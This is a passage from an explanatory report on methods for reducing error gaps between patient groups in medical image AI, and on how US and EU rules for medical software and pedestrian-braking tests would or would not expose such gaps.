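where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $L_g$ is the average loss in group $g$. The training procedure gives each group an influence $q_g$. At each step, it multiplies $q_g$ by $e^{\eta L_g}$, where $\eta$ is a small constant, rescales the influences so that they add up to one, and adjusts the network accordingly. A group with a high loss gains influence until its loss falls. Developers need group labels for the training images, and also for the validation images if they want to choose settings by the worst group's results. New patients need no group label.

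Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where the task was to recognise blond hair. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men, so a network can learn to treat a man's face as a sign of dark hair. The researchers divided the images into four groups by hair colour and sex. The table shows percentage accuracy on new images.

| Training | Penalty on large weights | Average | Worst group |
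|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Standard | 94.8 | 41.1 |
| Group DRO | Standard | 94.7 | 41.1 |
| Ordinary | Strong | 95.8 | 37.8 |
| Group DRO | Strong | 93.5 | 86.7 |

With the standard penalty, both networks classified nearly all training images correctly in every group, so group DRO had almost no loss left to reduce. With the strong penalty, group DRO more than doubled the worst group's accuracy. Reweighting also worked well when the researchers tuned the regularisation, reaching 83.3% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 88.9% for group DRO. In a language task, however, reweighting did slightly worse than ordinary training.

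These conditions were favourable because the researchers knew the shortcut and chose groups that exposed it. A hospital could likewise treat collapsed lungs without a chest drain as a separate group, but only if someone had labelled the drains. Dividing patients by sex or race might not isolate that shortcut. Group DRO also assumes that better training can reduce the worst group's loss. If the loss is high because the labels are wrong or the images are blurred, the method pushes the network to fit those flaws, possibly at the expense of other groups.

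### Removing group information from the features

Adversarial training uses three networks. The network $f$ turns the image into features, $c$ predicts the disease from those features, and $d$, called the adversary, is trained to predict the patient's group from the same features.

$$\min_{f,\,c}\;\max_{d}\;\; L_{\text{disease}}(f, c) - \lambda\, L_{\text{group}}(f, d)$$

The adversary learns to recognise the group, while $f$ learns features that make the disease easy to predict and the group hard to predict. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between these two aims. The method needs group labels only during training.

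Adversarial removal of group information assumes that the diagnosis doesn't depend on that information. This fails when the same features indicate both the disease and the group, or when prevalence differs between groups. Suppose 10% of group A and 20% of group B are sick. A perfect classifier flags 10% and 20%, so its answers contain some information about the group. Without that information in its features, the classifier would have to flag the same share of both groups. A conditional version avoids this conflict by hiding the group only among patients with the same diagnosis. A weak adversary can also miss group information that remains in the features, which makes the removal look more complete than it is.

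### A separate threshold for each group

Group thresholds leave the trained model unchanged. The model flags a patient from group $g$ if the score $s$ is at least $t_g$, and developers use validation data to choose $t_g$ so that

$$P(s < t_g \mid \text{sick},\, g) = m$$

for the same target miss rate $m$ in every group. This assumes that the validation patients resemble future ones and that the scores rank patients well within each group. Because lowering a group's threshold also raises its false-positive rate, one threshold per group can't generally equalise both error rates.

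Unlike the training methods, using a separate threshold for each group requires knowing every new patient's group. It is therefore unsuitable for closing the age gap in pedestrian detection, because a car can't set a threshold based on the age of someone it hasn't detected yet.

### Levelling down

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) describes how trying to equalize error rates can harm patients without helping anyone. The example below applies their reasoning to the 900 sick patients in group A and 100 in group B from the first worked example.

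| | Missed in A | Missed in B | Error gap (points) | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90 (10%) | 30 (30%) | 20 | 120 |
| Lower threshold for B | 90 (10%) | 20 (20%) | 10 | 110 |
| Also a higher threshold for A | 180 (20%) | 20 (20%) | 0 | 200 |
| Worse model for everyone | 315 (35%) | 40 (40%) | 5 | 355 |

Lowering B's threshold finds ten more sick patients. Suppose lowering it further would cause too many false alarms. The developer can still close the remaining gap by raising A's threshold, but then the model misses 90 more sick patients in A and finds no more in B.

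Common fairness methods can lead to this result because they select the most accurate model that has equal error rates across groups. Reclassifying patients whose scores are close to the threshold reduces accuracy the least, so the most accurate solution is usually to raise one group's performance and lower the other's until they meet. In the example, if A's higher threshold also prevented 90 false alarms, accuracy would not fall.

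Mittelstadt and colleagues ran sample programs from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, on income and credit data. Both toolkits narrowed the gap between groups partly by making results worse for the better-served group. Fairness reports often give only the gap, so users may not notice this decline. The researchers propose setting a minimum performance level for every group instead. If the hospital in the example allowed a miss rate of at most 20%, it could lower B's threshold and leave A's unchanged.

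Fairness methods can also make a neural network worse for everyone, as in the table's last row. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022) compared existing methods on CelebA, and all of them lowered accuracy for both men and women. Their explanation is that a large network makes almost no errors on its training images, so the error gap there is already close to zero. The gap appears only on new images, where a rule applied to the training images can't correct it.

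Researchers tried generating synthetic images instead. In one test with 10,000 training images, this raised accuracy for the worse-served sex from 85.7% to 85.9%. In their main comparison, however, it also raised the miss rate, so a method that improves the worst group's accuracy might still be unsuitable for a screening program.

### The MEDFAIR benchmark

*MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022) compared ordinary training with ten alternatives on ten medical datasets. The datasets ranged in size from 110 brain scans to 370,955 chest X-rays, and others contained skin images, CT scans, and photographs or scans of the retina. The alternatives included resampling, group DRO, three adversarial methods and two other ways of separating disease information from group information. The researchers trained more than 7,000 models and ranked the methods by overall AUC, the worst group's AUC and the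 gap in AUC between groups.

No alternative was significantly better than ordinary training on any of these measures, whether the test images came from the training dataset or a different one. SWAD, which averages the network's weights over many training steps and doesn't use group labels, ranked first for overall AUC and the worst group's AUC, but its advantage was not significant.

How developers chose among finished models made more difference. They usually train many versions with different settings and keep the one with the best overall result. Zong and colleagues instead considered only versions in which no group could do better without another doing worse, and kept the one with the highest AUC for its worst group. This significantly improved the worst group's AUC without a significant loss in overall AUC. The method needs group labels only for the validation images and does not change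 the training.

The benchmark is designed to identify methods that work across many datasets, so it can miss one that works well for a particular cause of bias. Real datasets often combine several causes, which Zong and colleagues say may explain the poor results. They also suggest that the right goal depends on the use. For diagnosis, they favour making results as good as possible for the worst-performing group. For allocating scarce resources such as intensive care beds, equal performance across groups matters more, because a bed given to one patient isn't available to another.

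### Error gaps at new hospitals

MEDFAIR's rankings use only the AUC. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, focused on error rates at a threshold. They trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, covering every combination of

- four labels ("no finding", enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs and collapsed lung);
- four attributes (age, race, sex, and race and sex together);
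- six training methods (ordinary training, resampling, group DRO, plain and conditional adversarial training, and averaging of the network's weights);
- twelve settings and three random starting points.

They also trained models on skin images from ISIC and retinal photographs from the ODIR collection. They mainly measured the gap in miss rates or, for "no finding", the gap in the share of sick patients declared healthy.

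Ordinary training produced error gaps between patient groups in all three kinds of image. On chest X-rays, the gap between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 reached 30 percentage points. The researchers then froze each model's features and trained a new last layer to predict the patient's group. Models whose features better predicted the group tended to have larger error gaps. The correlation, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship, was 0.82 for age and "no finding", 0.81 for age and an enlarged heart, 0.71 for race and fluid around the lungs, and 0.59 for sex and a collapsed lung.

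Yang and colleagues conclude that the models use demographic shortcuts. The correlations fit that explanation but don't prove it, since the same training settings could affect both the features and the gap. Applying a single threshold to groups with different prevalence could also explain some of the gaps, as in the earlier chest X-ray studies.

Several methods closed the gaps on new images from the original hospital. For detecting an enlarged heart, ordinary training left a miss-rate gap of about 20 points between the oldest and youngest adults. Group DRO and adversarial training closed it with a similar AUC. Results were comparable for skin and eye images. This doesn't contradict MEDFAIR, because a method can equalise miss rates by shifting one group's scores without ranking patients any better. If a method only does this, a separate threshold for that group might achieve the same result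 without retraining.

For the "no finding" label, models with more equal error rates had larger differences in calibration between groups, with correlations between −0.45 and −0.85 depending on the attribute. A score of 0.2 from such a model could correspond to different risks for patients in different groups. These models also had lower F1 scores.

Yang and colleagues then tested the chest X-ray models on five other collections, from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. Models with a high AUC in Boston generally had a high AUC elsewhere, but their error gaps in Boston were a less reliable guide to their gaps elsewhere. Across the 16 combinations of label and attribute, the correlation between the two gaps was negative in five and only weakly positive in three. It was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs when patients were grouped by age, but −0.50 for a collapsed lung when they were grouped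 by both race and sex, meaning that models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger ones elsewhere.

A gap changes when the move to a new hospital affects the groups differently:

$$\text{gap}_{\text{new}} = \text{gap}_{\text{old}} + (\Delta_B - \Delta_A)$$

where $\Delta$ is the change in each group's error rate. One "no finding" model trained at Stanford had almost no gap between women and men there. In Boston, the share of sick patients it declared healthy rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, which left a gap of 3.2 points.

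Developers usually have to choose a model before they see data from the hospitals that will use it. Yang and colleagues compared eight selection rules that used only data from the training hospital, and considered only models with an AUC close to that of the best ordinary model. Across 42 combinations of outside dataset, label and attribute, choosing the model whose features contained the least information about a patient's group led to smaller error gaps between groups than choosing the model with the smallest gap at the training hospital. Among the training methods, adversarial training gave the smallest average gap on the outside datasets.

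The study reports P values as small as 10⁻¹¹⁷ for these comparisons, which is far too small for 42 results per method. The test probably counted random resamples as independent observations, as in the CheXzero study. In the MIT News article *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, Trafton describes the adversarial models as only slightly fairer on new patients than models trained to protect the worst group. Study co-author Haoran Zhang advises hospitals in the same article to test outside models thoroughly on their own data. But according to *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications*, a new hospital will usually lack the expert labels for such a test because they are expensive.

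### When removing group information can help

Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, give a theoretical reason why removing group information rarely improves performance at the original hospital. They divide the contents of an image into features caused by the disease, $X_Z$, and features related to the group, $X_A$. In a photograph of a skin lesion, these could be the lesion itself and the colour of the surrounding skin. A dataset is unbiased, by their definition, if the group features add nothing to the prediction of the label $Y$:

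$$P(Y \mid X_Z) = P(Y \mid X_Z, X_A)$$

Removing group information from a model trained on biased data makes it less accurate on test images from the same source, because those images have the same bias and the group features help predict their labels. If the training data are unbiased, an ideal model doesn't use the group features, so removing them changes nothing. Removal can therefore change the model without lowering its performance only when the new data differ from the training data.

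In the earlier example of women over and under 40, a model that ignored age had equal error rates in both groups but underestimated the younger women's probability of being healthy.

The proof assumes unlimited training data. With few images, an ordinary model may learn useless group features by chance, and removing them could help. The proof also defines performance as agreement with the test labels, so if doctors had underdiagnosed women, a model that ignored sex could score worse and still serve women better.

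Jones and colleagues tested the argument in 660 training runs, using the eleven combinations of dataset and attribute from the earlier mislabelling experiments. When training and test images came from the same unaltered data, adversarial training never clearly beat ordinary training. The researchers then biased the training data by removing, altering or relabelling some of one group's images, and tested the models on unaltered data.

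Adversarial training helped the disadvantaged group when the images had been altered and the group was easy to recognise. It did little against missing images or wrong labels. When the group was hard to recognise, it substantially reduced accuracy for both groups, perhaps because the features that revealed the group were also needed for the diagnosis.

Chest X-rays reveal age, sex and race very clearly, so they are among the images where removing that information has the best chance of working. This fits Yang and colleagues' results at other hospitals, although they measured gaps between groups and Jones and colleagues measured accuracy. A convincing test on real data is difficult because it requires an unbiased test set, and developers who had unbiased data could train on them instead.

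### Two methods from 2026

Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues (2026), in *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification*, add two penalties to the usual loss. In each small batch of training images, the method compares all groups defined by age, race or sex and finds the one whose sick patients have the lowest average score. It then calculates

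$$M^{+} = \log\!\!\sum_{i\ \text{healthy}}\! e^{z_i} \;+\; \log\!\!\sum_{\substack{i\ \text{sick, in}\\ \text{worst group}}}\! e^{-z_i}$$

where $z_i$ is the log-odds of the score. The first term is close to the highest score among all healthy patients, and the second is close to minus the lowest score among the worst group's sick patients. If $M^{+}$ is above zero, which roughly means that some of these sick patients score lower than some healthy ones, the method adds a penalty proportional to it. A matching penalty applies to the group whose healthy patients have the highest average score.

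The researchers measured the remaining disparity as

$$1 - \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{lowest sensitivity}}{\text{highest sensitivity}} + \frac{\text{lowest false-positive rate}}{\text{highest false-positive rate}}\right)$$

which is 0 when all groups have equal error rates. The table shows the results for ordinary training and the new method.

| | Eye scans, ordinary | Eye scans, new | Chest X-rays, ordinary | Chest X-rays, new |
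|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.402 | 0.269 | 0.335 | 0.153 |
| Race | 0.398 | 0.249 | 0.316 | 0.174 |
| Sex | 0.261 | 0.161 | 0.112 | 0.054 |
| Average | 0.354 | 0.226 | 0.254 | 0.127 |

The AUC fell by only 0.006 on the eye scans and 0.007 on the X-rays. The disparities are relative differences, not percentage points, so false-positive rates of 1% and 2% count as much as rates of 20% and 40%. Adversarial training reached an average disparity of 0.154 on the X-rays, and the standard errors are too large to establish that the new method is better. The researchers repeated the training with six random starting points but did not test the models at another hospital. They also included only X-rays that showed at least one of three conditions, whereas some patients at a clinic have none of them.

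Shoby, Palmer and Kurian (2026), in *Neuron Incidence Redistribution for Fairness in Medical Image Classification*, propose a method that needs no group labels in training. They examined the neurons in a skin classifier's second-to-last layer that responded most strongly to diseased lesions in young women. The same neurons responded even more strongly to diseased lesions in older men, and generally reacted more to men and older people whether or not they had the disease. Because a few neurons seemed to combine signs of disease with signs of age and sex, the researchers spread the evidence over more of them. For each neuron $j$, they calculate an average response, weighted by the predicted probability of disease $p_i$:

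$$\phi_j = \frac{\sum_i p_i\,h_{ij}}{\sum_i p_i}$$

where $h_{ij}$ is the neuron's response to image $i$. They then add 0.1 times the variance of these averages to the loss, which discourages the network from relying on a few neurons. The table shows the gaps in percentage points.

| Dataset and attribute | Miss rate, before | Miss rate, after | False positives, before | False positives, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
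| Skin (HAM10000), age | 10.81 | 0.93 | 12.82 | 12.32 |
| Skin (HAM10000), sex | 12.04 | 0.74 | 7.16 | 4.12 |
| Eye scans, age | 11.76 | 9.42 | 12.69 | 1.80 |
| Eye scans, sex | 7.23 | 5.61 | 2.23 | 4.79 |
| Eye scans, race | 3.36 | 3.03 | 15.68 | 10.66 |

On the skin images, the gaps in miss rates almost disappeared and the AUC rose from 0.897 to 0.903. On the eye scans, the improvement was smaller, the gap in false-positive rates between women and men widened, and the AUC fell from 0.847 to 0.817.

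The test has several weaknesses. The researchers split the skin collection by image, so pictures of one lesion could appear in both the training and test sets. They gave no measure of uncertainty and used no outside data. The eye test set had about 660 scans, or about 220 for each racial group, and roughly half showed glaucoma. With so few patients, a difference of about 10 points between two groups could be due to chance.

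Neither paper reports error rates for each group, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from finding more disease in the worse-served group and how much came from performing worse on the better-served group.

### Arguments for and against group thresholds

The main argument for setting separate thresholds for each group is that sick people should have the same chance of having their illness detected whatever their group. A hospital can also reset the thresholds using data from its own patients, which helps when gaps between groups vary from place to place. It can improve detection in one group without changing the threshold for another, so it doesn't have to reduce the gap by making detection worse in the better-served group.

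Using a different threshold for each group means that patients with the same risk may receive different treatment. If the scores are calibrated, two people with a 25% probability of disease could get different results because one is recorded as Black and the other as white. Those who favour a single threshold consider this unfair even if separate thresholds make the miss rates equal.

Thresholds set for small groups are unreliable. Suppose the validation set contains 20 sick patients from one group, and developers choose the threshold that misses two of them. The measured miss rate is 10%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 32%. A threshold based on 20 patients could therefore create a larger gap than the one it was meant to close. Overlapping groups make this worse. A young Black woman belongs to three groups that may each have a different threshold, and giving every combination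 its own threshold leaves very few patients for setting each one.

Race-specific thresholds also depend on hospital records of race, which are often wrong, and a wrong entry would give a patient the wrong threshold. Someone with more than one racial background may not fit any of the available groups. Race may stand in for something that doctors could measure directly, such as the severity of the disease or the type of scanner.

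Using a different threshold because of a patient's race or sex openly treats people differently, which anti-discrimination law often restricts. Whether equal detection rates would justify this may depend on the country, the attribute and the evidence of benefit. A single threshold also carries some legal risk, because some laws cover neutral rules that disadvantage one group.

A hospital can avoid using group membership in individual decisions by lowering the threshold for flagging disease in all patients until the miss rate in the worst-served group is acceptable. This finds more disease in every group and doesn't require staff to know a new patient's race. But it also increases false alarms in every group, including those whose miss rate was already low.

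## What regulators require makers to test and disclose

The main American and European rules on medical image software and pedestrian braking don't limit how much error rates can differ between groups. Some can still reveal a difference, because they require makers to test with particular dummies or examine their data for bias. Some of the rules are guidance, which describes what a regulator would like to see but doesn't bind makers, and two of the laws below don't fully apply yet.

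| Rule or recommendation | Who has to act | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | Makers of medical software | Not binding |
| 45 CFR 92.210 (US) | Hospitals, doctors, insurers | Law |
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Makers of high-risk AI | Law; applies to medical devices from August 2028 |
| FMVSS 127 (US) | Carmakers | Law; compliance due in September 2029, possibly 2031 |
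| UN Regulation 152 | Carmakers selling in the EU | Law |
| Euro NCAP ratings | Carmakers | Voluntary |
| STANDING Together | People who build or use health datasets | Voluntary |

### FDA clearance and its public summaries

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates only some AI health software as medical devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). It does regulate medical image classifiers. Congress exempted certain programs that support doctors' decisions, but Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) explains that programs that analyse medical images don't qualify.

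Most medical image classifiers reach the American market through 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that its product is about as safe and effective as one already on sale. If the older product misses more disease in women than in men, a new one with the same gap can still compare well with it.

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software recommends that makers test on patients like those the device is meant for, describe the test patients' age, sex, race and ethnicity, and report performance separately for such groups. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* says the FDA also increasingly expects makers to monitor performance after a product goes on sale. The FDA later put the final version of the guidance on its B-list, which is for documents it will publish if resources permit.

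A final version would not be binding either. The FDA says its guidance documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities", as quoted by the law firm Knobbe Martens. But FDA reviewers can ask for subgroup results before they clear a product, so a maker that leaves them out risks a delay.

Further guidance, from August 2025, covers changes made after clearance. A maker can describe in advance how it intends to modify a program and how it will assess each modification. If the maker plans to check only overall performance, it could miss a new gap in error rates between groups.

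Doctors and patients see only the summary that the FDA publishes for each product. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024) covers the summaries of 692 AI devices authorised between 1995 and 2023. Only 3.6% gave the race or ethnicity of the patients in the tests, and 81.6% did not give their ages. The makers may have sent the FDA more detail in confidence, so these figures measure public disclosure, not testing. They also predate the draft guidance, so they can't show whether it has had any effect. A hospital choosing between two of these products usually could not have used the summaries to compare how well they worked for patients of different races.

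### The American rule on discrimination through decision tools

Section 92.210 of the federal health regulations binds hospitals, doctors and insurers that receive federal money, but not the makers of the classifiers they use. HHS, the US health department, issued it in May 2024 as part of a wider rule against discrimination in health care. The definition of a decision tool is broad and includes software that is itself a medical device, according to Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI*.

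CustomsMobile's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* reproduces the text as it stood in February 2026, and eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* still listed the surrounding regulations in July. The section has three parts:

- Hospitals and other covered organisations must not discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through their use of such tools.
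- They must make reasonable efforts to identify tools with "input variables or factors that measure" one of these attributes.
- For each tool they identify, they must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

The second part works well for a formula that takes the patient's race as an input, but poorly for an image classifier. A chest X-ray model may take only the X-ray as input, even though a network can recognise race from it. A hospital could reasonably conclude that such a model has no variable that measures race and never examine it. The general ban would still apply, but it doesn't explicitly require the hospital to compare error rates.

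Hospitals also depend on makers for information. According to DLA Piper (2024), HHS intended developers of certified health record software to tell them whether a tool uses race, sex, age or similar attributes. But an imaging program that a hospital buys separately may not be part of any certified system, and a list of inputs would not show what the program infers from the pixels.

### The EU AI Act

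Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could harm people's health or lead to discrimination, and to take appropriate measures against them. The data must be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used, and makers must document how they collected and labelled it. Another article requires the instructions for use to state, where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups.

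An AI medical device is high-risk if an independent body has to assess it before sale, and most diagnostic image software falls into this class. Makers don't have to comply with the high-risk rules yet, because a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The amendments took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for those embedded in regulated products, including medical devices. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that one reason for the delay was that the technical standards for putting the law into practice were not ready.

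Two exceptions could weaken the duty further. Products already on sale when the duty takes effect are exempt until their makers change the design significantly. The EU can also stop applying parts of the AI Act in sectors whose own laws already impose similar requirements, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).

To look for racial bias, a maker needs to know patients' race, which European data protection law treats as especially sensitive. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the new Article 4a, which allows the use of such data to detect and correct bias, but only if it is strictly necessary and synthetic or anonymised data would be inadequate. The maker must limit re-use, keep the data secure and delete it after correcting the bias. The European Commission had proposed a looser test, but lawmakers restored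 the strict one, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*.

The deletion rule protects patients but makes repeated audits harder, because a maker that has deleted its data on patients' race would have to collect it again to check an updated model. Age and sex are not among the sensitive categories, so checking for unequal errors by age or sex is legally simpler.

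### STANDING Together

The international STANDING Together project drew up 29 voluntary recommendations for health datasets, 18 for people who create datasets and 11 for people who use them. Alderman, Palmer and colleagues published them in December 2024 in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*.

Dataset creators should document who is in the dataset and who is missing, how they recorded attributes such as race and sex, where the labels came from, and any biases they know of. Dataset users should identify the groups most at risk of harm from their product, test its performance for those groups, and disclose when they have too little data to do so.

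This would have helped with several problems in earlier studies. Developers reading such documentation for MIMIC-CXR would learn that race is missing for patients who never entered intensive care and that software wrote the disease labels, though the documentation would not correct either fault. The recommendations carry no penalty, so they depend on journals, funders and hospitals to require them.

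### The American braking standard

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127) requires new cars and light trucks to brake automatically for pedestrians. In the tests, the vehicle has to stop or slow down without touching a pedestrian dummy. The table lists the pedestrian tests in eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*.

| Dummy's movement | Dummy | Car's speed (km/h) | Light |
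|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses from the right, near the edge of the car's path | Adult | 10–60 | Day |
| Crosses from the right, to the middle of the path | Adult | 10–60 | Day and dark |
| Crosses from the left | Adult | 10–60 | Day |
| Crosses from behind parked vehicles | Child | 10–50 | Day |
| Stands still | Adult | 10–55 | Day and dark |
| Walks ahead of the car, in the same direction | Adult | 10–65 | Day and dark |

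Daylight means at least 2,000 lux, about as bright as an overcast day. Darkness means no more than 0.2 lux, roughly the light of a full moon, and testers try low and high beams separately. They don't test in rain or fog.

NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) describes the adult dummy as representing a man of average size and the child dummy as representing a 6- to 7-year-old. Both wear a long-sleeved black shirt, blue trousers and black shoes. Their skin may be any colour in a range from very dark to very light. The international standard for pedestrian dummies doesn't specify skin colour, so NHTSA used the range from the standard for cyclist dummies.

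The tests therefore allow dummies with dark skin, but testers don't vary skin colour, so a car can pass without anyone comparing its braking for a light and a dark dummy. Several commenters supported NHTSA's aim of ensuring that braking systems detect pedestrians of all skin colours. NHTSA agreed that sensors should detect more than light skin, but noted that no commenter had supplied data showing that current systems don't.

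Commenters also asked for dummies with wheelchairs, walkers or canes, and for one representing a small woman. NHTSA said that dummies with mobility aids needed more research and that it knew of no specifications for a small female dummy. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) said there was no evidence that current systems were tuned only to the adult male dummy. NHTSA also said it did not know enough to specify other clothing for the dummies objectively, so its tests would miss the failure that IIHS later found with reflective strips.

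NHTSA does not run its child pedestrian test in the dark, reasoning that children rarely run out from behind parked cars at night and that a nighttime test would be impractical. In Li and colleagues' study, however, research detectors missed children much more often at night than by day.

The dark tests are difficult even with an adult pedestrian. NHTSA ran them on six cars from the 2023 model year. With low beams, four cars avoided an adult crossing from the right, three avoided one standing still, and only one avoided an adult walking ahead of the car. With high beams, five avoided the crossing adult, six avoided the one standing still, and four avoided the one walking ahead.

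Carmakers have until September 1, 2029 to comply with FMVSS 127, the automatic emergency braking standard. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) report in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* that an industry association challenged the standard in court in January 2025 and that the case is on hold. On November 24, 2026, the government proposed moving the deadline to September 2031 for large makers and 2032 for small ones. According to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, preliminary tests showed that cars from the 2025 model year still had trouble at high speed and in low light. The proposal is open for comment, so the 2029 deadline stands for now.

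Buyers will learn little from the tests. NHTSA declined to make carmakers explain their systems' abilities and limits in owners' manuals, reasoning that automatic braking is a last resort and shouldn't change how people drive. It also refused to test the sensors separately from the brakes. The tests therefore measure whether the car avoids the collision, and no one has to measure or publish a detector's miss rates.

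### European braking tests

In the EU, a new car model needs official approval before sale, and its automatic braking must meet UN Regulation 152. The regulation relies on the same family of international standards for test dummies as FMVSS 127. As first adopted, it required braking for pedestrians only in daylight of at least 2,000 lux, so a car could meet it without braking for anyone in the dark. The data rules in Article 10 of the AI Act don't apply directly to cars, which have their own approval law.

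Euro NCAP, a consumer programme that awards cars up to five stars, goes further. It tests with adult and child dummies, and NHTSA chose its specifications for hair, skin and clothing partly to match those dummies. Some of the tests take place at night, mostly under street lights with low beams. The trade publication Driving Vision News reports that only one night test was done without street lights, and that it used high beams. Two thirds of the points come from daytime tests.

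A carmaker can sell a car with a poor rating, but buyers can see the rating. The star rating combines many results, so a good score with the adult dummy can offset a poor one with the child dummy. NHTSA knew of no consumer programme in 2024 that used a dummy of a small woman.

### Which rules would expose a gap in a chest X-ray program?

Suppose a program looks for collapsed lungs using only the X-ray. As in the first worked example, it misses 10% of the sick patients in group A and 30% of those in group B, a racial minority.

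A public summary that gave only the overall sensitivity of 88% would hide the gap. If the maker followed the FDA's draft guidance and reported each group separately, the gap would be obvious with 100 sick patients from B but might look like chance with ten.

Section 92.210 probably wouldn't expose the gap, because the hospital would see no input for race and have no specific duty to look further. If the hospital did find the gap, it would have to consider whether continuing to use the program was discrimination. Article 10 would be more useful, since from August 2028 a maker selling a new program in the EU will have to look for such biases and act on them. But the article sets no minimum number of patients and no maximum acceptable gap, so much will depend on the standards and how strictly assessors apply them.

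Biased labels are harder to detect. If the maker used radiologists' reports for both training and testing, the subgroup results that the FDA recommends could fail to show that the radiologists had missed collapsed lungs more often in group B. A dataset description that followed STANDING Together would at least show where the labels came from, and an assessor under Article 10 could ask the maker to have other radiologists reread some of the images.

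### Which rules would expose a gap in a braking system?

A hypothetical car recognises both an adult and a child test dummy in good time by day. In the dark, it recognises the 170 cm adult dummy at 35 metres but the 110 cm child dummy only at about 23 metres, because the child dummy looks smaller to the camera. The car starts braking half a second after it recognises a dummy and decelerates at 8 metres per second squared.

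At 60 km/h (37 mph), the car needs about 26 metres to stop. It avoids the adult but is still moving at about 25 km/h when it hits the child. At 65 km/h, the highest speed in the pedestrian tests, it needs 29 metres and still stops for the adult. The car therefore passes every pedestrian test in FMVSS 127, because the tests in the dark use only an adult dummy. Adding the child dummy to the existing dark crossing test would expose the problem.

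The standard would catch a car that failed to recognise children even in daylight, because the car would hit the child dummy. Its maker could not legally sell it in the United States after the deadline. But a car that failed to recognise people in wheelchairs could pass every test, day and night.
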